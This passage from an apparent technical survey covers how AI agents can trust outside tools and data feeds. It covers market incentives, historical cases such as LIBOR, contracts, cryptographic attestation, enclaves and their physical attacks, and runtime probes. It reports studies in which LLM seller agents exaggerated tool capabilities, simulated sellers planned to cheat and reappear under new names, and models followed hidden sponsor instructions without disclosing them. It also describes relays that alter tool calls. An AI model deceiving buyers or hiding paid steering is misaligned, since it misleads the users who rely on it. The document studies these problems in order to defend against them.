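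Wang proposes that the registry show each tool's limits as structured fields and hide the vendor's sales text. When the limits were numeric, this raised nano's correct picks from 49% to 88%. With the sales text left beside the fields, the figure was only 75%. In an earlier, exploratory test, a warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of just one of five models. However, Wang tested the fields on pairs of listings with accurate values. A vendor could enter a false number, so the registry would still have to check what the tools do.

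### Sellers that write their own listings

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let agents sell as well as buy. They took ten popular tools advertised as providing Amazon data and ten advertised as providing Instagram data. Before opening the market, they ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 facts, such as price or rating, it returned for each. This gave them 360 questions per platform and a record of which tools could answer each one. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four tools could answer none.

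Each tool had a seller agent, which saw an example of the tool's real output, the rival descriptions and the number of times buyers had picked each tool. Its only goal was to get its tool picked more often, and its instructions included nothing about honesty. In each of nineteen rounds, the sellers rewrote their tools' descriptions, and then Claude Code or Codex chose a tool for every question from the descriptions alone.

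The sellers' descriptions came to claim more than the tools delivered under all five seller models, and in most cases the best tool lost business:

| Seller model | Best tool's final share, Amazon (63% at first) | Best tool's final share, Instagram (80% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

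Buyers did much worse only when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the seller. On Amazon, its descriptions each listed an average of 5.6 facts that the tool usually failed to return, compared with 0.4 in the vendors' originals and at most 1.6 under the other models. Gemini also copied the wording of the most popular tools. Once the descriptions looked alike, buyers chose the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions. Their success rate on Amazon fell from almost 90% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random. On Instagram, it fell from 74–80% to 40%.

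With the other four seller models, buyers' success rose in 11 of 16 markets and never ended more than seven points below where it started. A longer list of facts can help a buyer choose if most of them are true. The best tool lost business to other capable tools, so honest vendors suffered more than buyers did.

Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included an extra sentence asking them to claim only what their tools return. But vendors write those instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out. Buyers in the experiment also couldn't punish a bad seller by avoiding a tool that had already failed them, because they began each question with no memory and saw no vendor names, prices or usage counts.

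### Web pages written for AI assistants

A company can also influence agents without offering a tool, by paying for web pages that agents are likely to retrieve. The trade calls this generative engine optimisation. For *GEOHunter* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues ordered two articles promoting a fictitious company from one such service in China. Starting from the accounts that published the articles, they searched for others that wrote about the same clients. They found 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that were probably promotional. The accounts on the video platform Bilibili had a median of nine followers, so the articles can't have been meant mainly for human subscribers.

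The researchers put nine product questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that could be retrieved. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

It is less clear how much the articles changed the answers. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%, but clients with more articles were not named more often, and some clients were already well known. A Chinese consumer programme provided better evidence of an effect in March 2026, when it showed that a service of this kind could, within days, get assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist.

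These campaigns also make one source look like many. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant to rank road bikes, it twice repeated a hierarchy that called one of the network's clients "king". Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles, so an agent that counted agreeing pages would have found plenty of apparent support.

### Sponsored results

Advertising inside tool results is still rare. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of it at 579 of 101,363 open MCP endpoints, or 0.57%. The true share could be higher, since the researchers couldn't test another 159,724 endpoints that required credentials. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Vendors have a reason to omit the label. In Wang's exploratory test, the label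 cut a promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points on four of five models, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) also found that shopping agents penalise sponsored products.

A model's own vendor may have sponsors as well. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. Hidden instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour the sponsoring airline, whose ticket cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In a related test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. These models are now old, but customers of a hosted service still can't see the instructions its operator adds.

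Steering doesn't always leave people worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A persuasive chatbot led many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But when they could swap the book for a dollar, they showed no significant sign of valuing their choice less. A deployer can also resist some steering with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request of about thirty tokens defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, though it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. Such a request can't help if the vendor has already removed the better options from the list.

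### LIBOR and credit ratings

Finance has decades of experience with data from interested parties. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Each day, a panel of banks submitted estimates of their own borrowing costs. When the panel had 16 banks, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. Contracts worth over $300 trillion depended on the results.

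The banks held many of those contracts themselves, so a tiny change in the rate could earn a trading desk a lot of money. During the financial crisis, a low submission also made a bank look healthier. Discarding the highest and lowest submissions limited the damage from one false figure but didn't eliminate it. A bank that moved its estimate from the middle to the bottom pushed another bank's lower figure into the average, and traders at several banks also worked together. Barclays settled with regulators in 2012 for about $450 million, and penalties for all the banks eventually totaled around $9 billion.

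In 2013 Britain began regulating banks' LIBOR submissions and made manipulating the rate a crime. A new administrator told banks to base their figures on real transactions where possible. But banks had largely stopped making the loans that LIBOR was meant to measure. Britain's financial regulator found that the panel banks had made only 15 suitable transactions in 2016 for one combination of currency and loan period. Most versions of LIBOR ended in 2021, and the main dollar versions ended in June 2023.

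SOFR, the American replacement for LIBOR, is calculated from actual overnight loans worth more than a trillion dollars a day. Banks don't submit estimates, so they can no longer manipulate the rate by submitting false ones. This part of the reform worked, although SOFR measures something slightly different from LIBOR because lenders in that market hold government bonds as security. A deployer buying exchange rates can apply the same principle by preferring a feed of completed trades to a feed of vendor estimates.

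Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the years between to test whether ratings depend on who pays. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. This is unusually clean evidence that a vendor's answers depend on who pays for them.

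The consequences were much worse for mortgage-backed securities. Of those that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, it later downgraded 73% to junk, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Bad assumptions about house prices also contributed, so the fees don't explain all of the downgrades.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced annual inspections of rating agencies, separated sales from analysis and made the agencies publish more about their past accuracy, but issuers still paid for the ratings. The act also exposed agencies to greater liability for ratings quoted in the sales documents of new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, which stalled the market for asset-backed securities. Within days, the securities regulator waived the requirement to include ratings. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that corporate bond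 ratings were lower after the law but no more accurate, with more false warnings. The agencies had apparently become more cautious to protect themselves.

### When competition and reputation are enough

The obvious reply is that vendors who mislead their customers lose them. Suppose a false answer earns a vendor g dollars, the customer's future business is worth V, and the chance that the customer finds out and leaves is d. Cheating pays only if

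g > d × V

In the payments example, the conversion vendor charges a percentage of the total. If the fee is 1%, using a rate of 1.21 instead of 1.10 adds $5,500 to the bill but only $55 to the fee. If discovery would lose the vendor $10,000 in future business, even a 1% chance of being caught means an expected loss of $100, which is more than the vendor gains. If the vendor had a secret arrangement to receive the whole $5,500, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 55% to deter it. A small fee can therefore be a safer conflict of interest than a large stake elsewhere, such as the LIBOR banks' trading positions.

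Reputation works best when customers can discover errors afterwards and the vendor expects to keep trading under the same name. An established exchange-rate vendor fits this description fairly well, unlike an anonymous server that appeared last week. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents sold goods and only buyers' ratings discouraged cheating. When asked about their plans, all the sellers showed an intention to cheat near the end, and about 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Human sellers also cheat before leaving a market. The paper cites research on eBay in which negative feedback rose 44% before sellers left.

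The agent also has to use reputation sensibly. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents built on 12 models favoured some sources even when the items met the same requirements, and sometimes chose worse items as a result. A well-known vendor may therefore keep winning business after its quality falls.

Competition can even make a vendor's answers less reliable if the person who pays is not the one who relies on them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch took market share from the two larger credit rating agencies, ratings became higher and less informative. Issuers pay for their ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency. Search engines that sell placement have a similar problem, since advertisers pay for results that other people use.

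### Paying for accuracy

The simplest remedy is to remove the conflict of interest. If the company pays the conversion vendor a flat fee per invoice, the vendor no longer earns more when the total is higher.

The company could also reduce the fee when an answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose the vendor supplies the exchange rate as well and still charges 1%. Each cent added to the rate raises the total by $500 and the fee by $5. The company compares the rate with the one its bank used and deducts k × e² dollars, where e is the error in cents. The vendor's gain from an error is

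5e − ke²

which is greatest when e = 5/(2k). With k = 1, the vendor does best by inflating the rate by 2.5 cents. With k = 50, the best error is only 0.05 cents. The deduction alone never quite removes the incentive, but with a flat fee the 5e disappears and the vendor does best by giving its most accurate estimate.

Some vendors might agree to put up a deposit that they lose if a claim proves false. Lei and colleagues tested this in their simulated market. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller $4, while selling a poor product as a good one earned $6. With a deposit of $8, a seller who was caught lost $2 overall. If buyers challenge a fraction c of false claims, lying earns 6 − 8c dollars on average, so honesty pays better once c exceeds a quarter. Cheated buyers had good reason to challenge, because it cost them $1 and they received the deposit.

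When deposits were available, misrepresented products fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and buyers and sellers both earned more. The researchers ran each set-up only five times. In later tests where sellers could message each other, there was much less cheating even without deposits, and in a simulated price war deposits made little difference. The result supports the theory but is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in a real market.

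Deposits and deductions both need someone to establish the truth afterwards. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a marketplace that sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. Its penalty to a seller's reputation is

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5%, excludes the complaints that an honest seller would get by chance. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes penalties harsher for trusted sellers because buyers check them less. With complaints at 20%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.575c, and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.35c.

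In simulations, this protected buyers better than the other policies tested. Telling seller agents to be honest still left false claims in 63% to 80% of listings under competitive pressure. But the penalty made agents more honest mainly when their own software reminded them that their reputation had fallen, and a marketplace can't make every vendor install that reminder. Buyers also have to notice an error before they can complain about it, and in the experiments with false data, agents usually accepted a plausible wrong answer.

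### Contracts and supplier rules

A contract can require the vendor to announce changes in advance, preferably early enough for the deployer to test the new version. Such notice directly addresses silent drift, but few vendors offer it voluntarily. Audit rights let the deployer check things the tool's answers don't reveal, such as where a feed gets its prices or whether companies pay for a higher search ranking.

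Liability is harder to obtain. Software vendors commonly limit damages to the fees the customer paid over the past year. For a tool that costs $20 a month, the limit would be $240, far less than the $5,500 that the false exchange rate costs the company. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for injury and for damage to personal property or data, so a company that overpays an invoice can't use them.

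Financial firms in the EU face stricter rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers their outside technology suppliers, including vendors of digital data services. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must include measurable performance targets, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, rights of inspection and audit, and a plan for leaving the vendor. European supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and the data vendor Bloomberg.

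DORA is mainly about keeping services secure and available. It doesn't require data such as exchange rates to be correct, although a bank could make accuracy one of the performance targets in a contract. Its rules also depend on the firm knowing its suppliers and having signed contracts with them. An agent that finds a free tool in a registry while it works can't negotiate audit rights, and there may be no identifiable company to sign a contract. A bank could hardly comply if it let an agent choose unknown tools for important work.

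Unlike monitoring, a contract can require a vendor to disclose an ownership stake, preserve its logs or pay for a loss, and it can set the fee so that the vendor has less reason to mislead. But a contract doesn't stop a bad payment from going out, and the vendor faces no penalty for a breach that nobody notices. Monitoring can block the payment, works even when the vendor is anonymous, and produces the evidence the deployer needs to claim under the contract.

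## Cryptographic constructions: what attestation proves

To recover money lost to a false exchange rate, the payments company has to show that the vendor sent that rate. The company's own log is weak evidence because it could have written the entry itself. Attestation can provide stronger evidence by linking a tool description, an answer or a running program to a particular source. The constructions differ in what they link, whom the deployer still has to trust and how much overhead they add. None of them can be used to check whether a rate of 1.21 is correct.

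### Signed tool definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The vendor puts a tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions into one document and signs it with a private key. The client then makes these checks:

1. It verifies the signature with the vendor's public key and rejects the tool if this fails.
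2. If the tool is new, or has a higher version number than the approved one, it asks the user for approval.
3. If the version number is the same but the hash of the content has changed, it records possible tampering and asks again.
4. If the version number is lower, it follows the deployer's policy, which may be to warn the user or block the tool.
5. It saves the version, hash and permissions of whatever the user approved.

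A client that saves a hash of a tool's approved definition can detect later changes without a signature. A signature helps most at first contact, because an impostor can copy a well-known tool's description but can't sign it with the real vendor's key. The client still has to get the right public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the client software or using a trusted registry, and either way the deployer has to trust whoever supplies the keys. Computing a signature takes well under a millisecond, so most of the added work is people approving new versions.

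Signing a tool's definition, like pinning its description, doesn't cover the code on the vendor's server. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool starts uploading financial documents under the same name and version. The vendor doesn't have to change the definition, so the old signature would remain valid. Bhatt and colleagues recommend adding a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal list of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. This would reveal a new kind of request, but not a change in what the server does with an existing one.

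The ETDI paper also claims that ETDI prevents tool poisoning, but it uses the term to mean one tool impersonating another. A vendor with a valid key could still sign a description that contains hidden instructions. For the exchange-rate feed, the signed definition might describe the output as "the market rate in dollars per euro", and the signature would be valid whether the feed returned 1.10 or 1.21.

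### Running the version that somebody audited

The Plugin4Shell flaw showed that an agent can report an approved version while running different code when nothing compares the two. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system that makes this comparison every time an agent loads a skill.

Under SIGIL, a developer submits a skill to a committee of auditors, who put down deposits and vote on whether to approve it. SIGIL records each approved version, its permissions and its audit report in a registry where any change to past entries can be detected. When an agent needs the skill, a program called the loader fetches the record, hashes the skill and compares the hash with the record. The loader adds the skill to the model's context only if they match, and limits the skill to the approved permissions.

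Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL on 1,079 published skills. It caught every altered copy stored on the user's machine, which only requires comparing hashes. The auditors, who had the harder job of deciding whether a skill was harmful, were right 97.6% of the time and approved 1.5% of the malicious skills. Looking up the record took between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry, and the local check took less than half a millisecond.

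The deployer has to trust the registry, the loader and a majority of the auditors, weighted by reputation. The company that runs the agent's software must also make the loader the only way to load a skill. If the payments agent used a skill that specified which exchange-rate feed to query, SIGIL would ensure that the agent got the approved address but wouldn't check the rate the feed returned.

### Signed answers

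A signature on each answer would protect the data itself, including the tool calls that a relay might alter. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed such a scheme, called sign-c, in *Rewriting the Response Path*. It resembles DKIM, which mail servers use to sign selected parts of an email so that the recipient can detect later changes.

Signing every byte of an answer would cause false alarms, because honest relays often reorder fields or change the spacing. sign-c instead signs only the tool call, as follows:

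1. A program at the provider converts the tool call to a standard form, in which field order and spacing make no difference, and signs it.
2. The relay forwards the answer. It can still read the fields it needs to direct traffic.
3. A small program next to the agent converts the received tool call to the same standard form and checks the signature with a stored key.
4. If the signature is wrong or missing, this program blocks the call before the agent can act on it.

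The program next to the agent also signs outgoing requests. Otherwise, a relay could change the exchange rate from 1.10 to 1.21 on its way to the model. The model would then order too large a payment, and the provider would correctly sign that order.

In tests on coding tasks, sign-c rejected all 411 altered tool calls and none of the originals. The best of the filters that looked for suspicious content caught only 30% of the alterations in one set of tasks and 9% in the other. sign-c added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took 17.8 seconds.

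The researchers ran the signing program on their own relay, so the test doesn't show whether providers are willing to adopt it. They also didn't test streamed answers, which arrive in pieces, or relays that translate between providers' formats. sign-c leaves the model's ordinary text unsigned. The client must also get the provider's key through a channel the relay doesn't control.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signature that covers the whole answer and the request that produced it. For a streamed answer, the signer links the pieces in a chain of hashes. In simplified form, if r is the hash of the request and hᵢ is the hash of piece i together with its position, then

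c₀ = hash(r)

cᵢ = hash(cᵢ₋₁, hᵢ)

The signer signs the last value in the chain, which would change if anyone added, removed or reordered a piece, or attached the answer to a different request. A relay allowed to alter requests, for example to add the company's standard instructions, attaches a signed receipt for the change. The client can also mark the signature as required, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error.

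Guan built a prototype and tested it with simulated services. He says a valid signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that a particular model produced the answer. A vendor that secretly served a cheaper model could still sign that model's answers.

If an exchange-rate vendor signed each rate with its currency pair and serial number, the payments company would no longer have to trust a reseller or relay to pass on the rate unchanged. Signing is probably the cheapest useful measure for a data feed, but only the vendor can introduce it.

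### Proving what a website returned

Most websites don't sign their data. If the payments company queries the feed directly, TLS assures it that the rate came from the right address. But if the conversion vendor fetches the rate and reports that it was 1.21, even a complete recording of the vendor's encrypted session with the feed wouldn't prove that the feed sent that rate.

The reason is that both ends of a TLS session share the same secret keys. In simplified form, the sender of a message m uses a key k to compute a tag

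t = MAC(k, m)

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that nobody can compute without the key. The receiver computes the tag again and checks that it matches. A match means that someone with the key wrote the message. The receiver knows that it didn't write the message itself, so the message must have come from the other end. An outsider can't rule out the receiver in this way, because the conversion vendor also has k and could have written "1.21" and computed a matching tag. The feed's certificate doesn't settle the matter either. The feed's server uses it to sign the opening of the session, not the data that follows.

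TLSNotary, a system from the Ethereum Foundation, solves this by bringing in a notary that holds part of the key:

1. The vendor and the notary open the session with the feed together. Each receives one share of the key, and neither knows the whole. The feed sees an ordinary TLS connection.
2. They encrypt the request jointly, using a technique called secure two-party computation that keeps each share secret from the other party.
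3. When the encrypted reply arrives, the vendor commits to it, which means that it can't change the reply later. It doesn't have the whole key at this point, so it can't have forged the tag.
4. The notary signs the commitment without seeing the contents.
5. The vendor shows the payments company the part of the reply that contains the rate, along with the notary's signature. It can keep other parts hidden, such as its password for the feed.

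The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system called DECO, which can also prove a statement about a page without revealing the page, for example that a credit score is above 700. The German supplier could, in principle, use it to prove that its bank lists the new account under its name, without revealing the balance. DECO also has a faster mode in which the checking party passes the encrypted traffic along without holding a share of the key. Allen and colleagues advise against this mode when the stakes are high, because an attacker who can redirect internet traffic may be able to defeat it.

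Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, measured how much TLSNotary slows down calls to hosted models:

| Model | Direct call | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

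The paper describes the overhead as typically less than three times the direct call, but by the 32nd message it was higher for four of the five models. Each message includes the whole conversation so far, so the amount to notarise keeps growing. A request for an exchange rate is short and needs no history. Including session setup, notarising a single short call to Ministral 8B added about two seconds, which would hardly matter for an invoice.

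The payments company has to trust the notary, because a notary that colluded with the vendor could help forge any reply. The vendor therefore shouldn't run the notary. Splitting the notary's role among several organisations would make collusion harder. Grigor and colleagues also warn that their scheme doesn't establish whether a proof is recent, so the vendor could present last week's rate with a genuine signature. The payments company could avoid both problems by acting as the notary itself, but the proof would then be much less convincing to anyone else.

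Even a perfect proof shows only that the feed's web address returned 1.21. Allen and colleagues make the same point with a weather site. A proof can show that the site reported rain in New York, but not that it rained. They add that a source's reputation is often a good guide to whether its data is right.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, runs a program in a protected part of a computer, where even the operating system can't read or change it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there:

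1. When the program loads, the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The client sends the enclave a random number.
3. The platform signs a document that contains the measurement, the random number and a key for an encrypted connection to the enclave.
4. The client checks that the signature traces back to the platform's maker and that the measurement matches the program it approved. It then connects using that key.

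The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old document, and the key ensures that the client is talking to the enclave it has just checked.

Attestation gives the deployer evidence that the server answering its calls is running a particular build, which code signing can't provide for a remote tool. If the conversion vendor published its source code, a reviewer could confirm that the program adds the $40 charge and no hidden markup, build it and calculate the measurement. The payments company could then check for that measurement whenever it connected. A rug pull that altered the program would change the measurement. The review still has to be good, because attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. It also doesn't cover outside services that the program calls.

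Town Crier, published in 2016, was an early use of this idea for data feeds. A program in an enclave receives a request, fetches the data from a website over TLS and returns it with an attestation. The website doesn't need to change, and the operator of the machine can't alter the result. Grigor and colleagues use a similar arrangement in a demonstration trading agent. The agent fetches public cryptocurrency prices through an enclave and uses TLSNotary for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain secret keys and possibly private instructions. In their tests, a model call sent through an enclave usually took less than 10% longer.

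Enclaves can also hold entire language models. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's version slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and has almost no effect on the speed of a 70-billion-parameter one. A hosting company could use it to prove which open-weight model it was running, so a deployer could check for model substitution directly instead of relying on statistical tests of the answers.

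### A sealed relay

*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, published in June 2026, applies remote attestation to relays. Its system, AEGIS, puts only the code that handles messages in an enclave and leaves accounts and billing on the operator's ordinary machine. The client checks the enclave before sending anything. The enclave then forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and the operator sees little more than encrypted traffic and the number of tokens to bill. Unlike sign-c, AEGIS needs no help from the model provider.

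Clients have to trust 851 lines of code, which is short enough to review. The researchers planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Anyone can rebuild the program from its source and compare the measurement with an entry in a public transparency log, so the operator can't quietly give one customer a different version.

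AEGIS blocked all four kinds of relay attack in the researchers' tests. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte one, plus 12 milliseconds to open each session. The operator can still refuse to forward a message and can see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces of an answer, which an attacker can sometimes use to reconstruct the text.

A similar relay for exchange rates would stop the operator from changing 1.10 to 1.21, but if the feed itself sent 1.21, the relay would deliver it unchanged.

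### Physical attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment for Battering RAM cost less than $50 and WireTap's about $1,000. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5 for under $1,000, according to a separate report by The Hacker News (2025).

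WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same memory address twice, the encrypted result is the same. An attacker can record these results and build a dictionary that maps them back to the original data. Intel's first enclaves had stronger memory protection, but Allen and colleagues explain that chip makers gave it up so that enclaves could use much more memory with little loss of speed.

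TEE.fail reports extracting secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Someone with such a key can sign a document falsely certifying that an approved program is running in an enclave. The paper also reports using stolen keys to run AI workloads outside any enclave while passing Nvidia's attestation checks.

Intel confirms in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that its enclaves aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this type. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers had proposed several remedies, including memory encryption that doesn't always turn the same data into the same ciphertext. Such changes would probably require new hardware.

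How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. A conversion vendor that owns its servers can open them and may have a reason to cheat, so attestation from those servers is weak evidence that the vendor hasn't tampered with them. If the vendor rents servers from a large cloud company, it normally has no physical access, but the deployer then has to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker. For example, the AEGIS prototype runs on Amazon's cloud, and its security claims exclude physical attacks. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that adds evidence that an enclave is on a registered machine in a secure data centre.

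### Zero-knowledge proofs of computation

A vendor can also prove which program it ran without special hardware. It first publishes a commitment C to the program f, such as a hash. For an input x, it runs the program and returns the output y with a proof π. The customer runs a checking procedure

Verify(C, x, y, π)

which accepts if y = f(x) for the committed program. A vendor who ran a different program would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. If the proof also hides secret data, such as the program's code or a model's weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. The customer has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a notary or a chip maker.

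Creating the proof takes a lot of computing. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Binding Agent ID* for five steps in an agent's work, including a check of its configuration and three rounds of a task. On an ordinary Apple computer, each step took between 9 and 19 milliseconds to run and between 15 and 40 seconds to prove, which is roughly 1,700 to 2,600 times as long. Checking a proof took between 14 and 93 milliseconds.

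Proving runs of language models is much harder. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which proving one run of a network with about 18 million parameters took around a minute on a powerful server. Leading language models are thousands of times larger. Specialised systems have reduced the computation needed, but the survey still describes them as early-stage. These systems also usually round the model's numbers to make proofs easier, so the proven output can differ slightly from the normal model's output.

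Some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In an optimistic scheme, the customer accepts an answer unless someone reruns the program and challenges the result within a set time. Checking an AI model this way is difficult because two machines that both run the program correctly can round numbers differently. Statistical proofs add only milliseconds, but they leave some chance that a false result will pass.

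The payments company doesn't need a proof of the conversion because it can calculate 50,000 × 1.10 + 40 = 55,040 itself. A proof could be useful if the feed's rate were the median of confidential quotes from twenty banks. The vendor could prove that it had correctly calculated the median of quotes the banks had signed, without revealing the quotes. The proof would still be valid even if most of the banks had submitted false quotes.

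### When the signed rate is false

If the vendor signed the false rate of 1.21, it can't plausibly blame a relay afterwards or accuse the company of inventing the figure, but the signature doesn't stop the company from overpaying. The vendor could still claim that its key was stolen, so the contract should specify who pays in that case.

A signed record also makes fee deductions and deposits easier to enforce, because both require proof of what the vendor sent. A signature from an anonymous vendor is much less useful, because the customer may have nobody to sue.

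Signatures can also expose a vendor that gives customers conflicting data. If two customers hold signed rates of 1.10 and 1.21 for the same currency pair and serial number, those two messages alone prove the conflict. Customers have to compare records to discover it, and a public transparency log would make that easier.

Finally, signatures help trace errors. The false rate could have come from the feed, a reseller, the conversion tool or the relay, but if it has a valid signature, the company knows that the error began with the feed or with someone who had its key. To get this benefit, the company should have an ordinary program check the signature and recalculate the payment just before sending it, because the model could receive a correctly signed rate and still copy it wrongly.

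### What deployers can use today

Most constructions designed specifically for agents are only proposals or prototypes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes ETDI as a proposal. MCP still has no standard way to sign tool definitions or messages. Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, attaches credentials to services, but Grigor and colleagues point out that this assumes the service's operator is honest.

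| Construction | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed tool definitions (ETDI) | Proposal with demonstration code |
| Binding audits to loaded skills (SIGIL) | Research prototype |
| Signed model answers (sign-c, AEX) | Research prototypes |
| Proofs of web sessions | Available through TLSNotary and several commercial services, mainly for blockchain applications |
| Enclaves | Sold by major cloud companies and used by several model hosts |
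| Sealed relays | AEGIS is a prototype, but other companies offer relays in enclaves |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Common in blockchain systems, rare and small-scale in AI |

Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchain programs, has built Town Crier and DECO into its products. Blockchain developers needed these tools early because their programs can't fetch outside data themselves and often make irreversible payments. A few agent projects have borrowed them. ElizaOS, a framework popular with cryptocurrency developers, has experimental support for enclaves and web-session proofs.

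Existing enclave-based relays protect customers less than AEGIS would. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, clients can check the enclave only after sending their data, and the enclave runs much more code than it would with AEGIS. The closest open-source example has 10,434 lines, compared with 1,236 for AEGIS by the same count.

The payments company could ask its exchange-rate vendor to include a signature as an extra field in each result, without waiting for a new version of MCP. It could get the vendor's public key when they sign the contract, and store every signed rate with the invoice it was used for.

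## Runtime checks: probes, several sources and alarms

A signed record may help the payments company recover money lost to a false exchange rate. To prevent the loss, the company has to notice the error before the payment goes out. It can compare a tool's answers with earlier ones, compare a feed with other feeds, and hold a payment when something looks wrong.

### Asking a tool the same questions again

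For €50,000 at a rate of 1.10, the conversion tool should always return $55,040, which is $55,000 plus the $40 transfer charge. The company can record that answer when it approves the tool and ask again later. ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026 together with their census of changing tools, does this systematically:

1. At approval, a program generates up to 512 valid inputs from the tool's input format and records the responses. Each input is a probe.
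2. Before the agent uses the tool, the program picks a secret random sample of the probes and sends them again.
3. It removes details that always change, such as timestamps, and scores each new response against the recorded one, from 0 for a match to 1 for a complete difference.
4. It refuses the tool if the average score is too high.

ProbeID can also pick out the genuine tool from several with identical descriptions, by choosing the one whose answers are closest to the record. Chen and colleagues prove that this choice is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

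m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)

Here m is the number of probes each candidate receives, n is the number of tools in the registry, k is the number of impostors added to it, and δ is the chance of error the deployer will accept. The margin γ is the smallest gap between a wrong tool's average score and the genuine tool's. If the genuine tool always matches its record and every impostor gives a completely different answer to at least 30% of inputs, γ is at least 0.3.

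The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of m independent scores differs from its true value by a given amount. For one candidate, the chance of a difference of γ/2 or more is at most 2e^(−mγ²/2). If every candidate's average is within γ/2 of its true value, the genuine tool must come out closest. Adding the bounds for all the candidates gives 2(n + k)e^(−mγ²/2), and keeping this below δ gives the formula.

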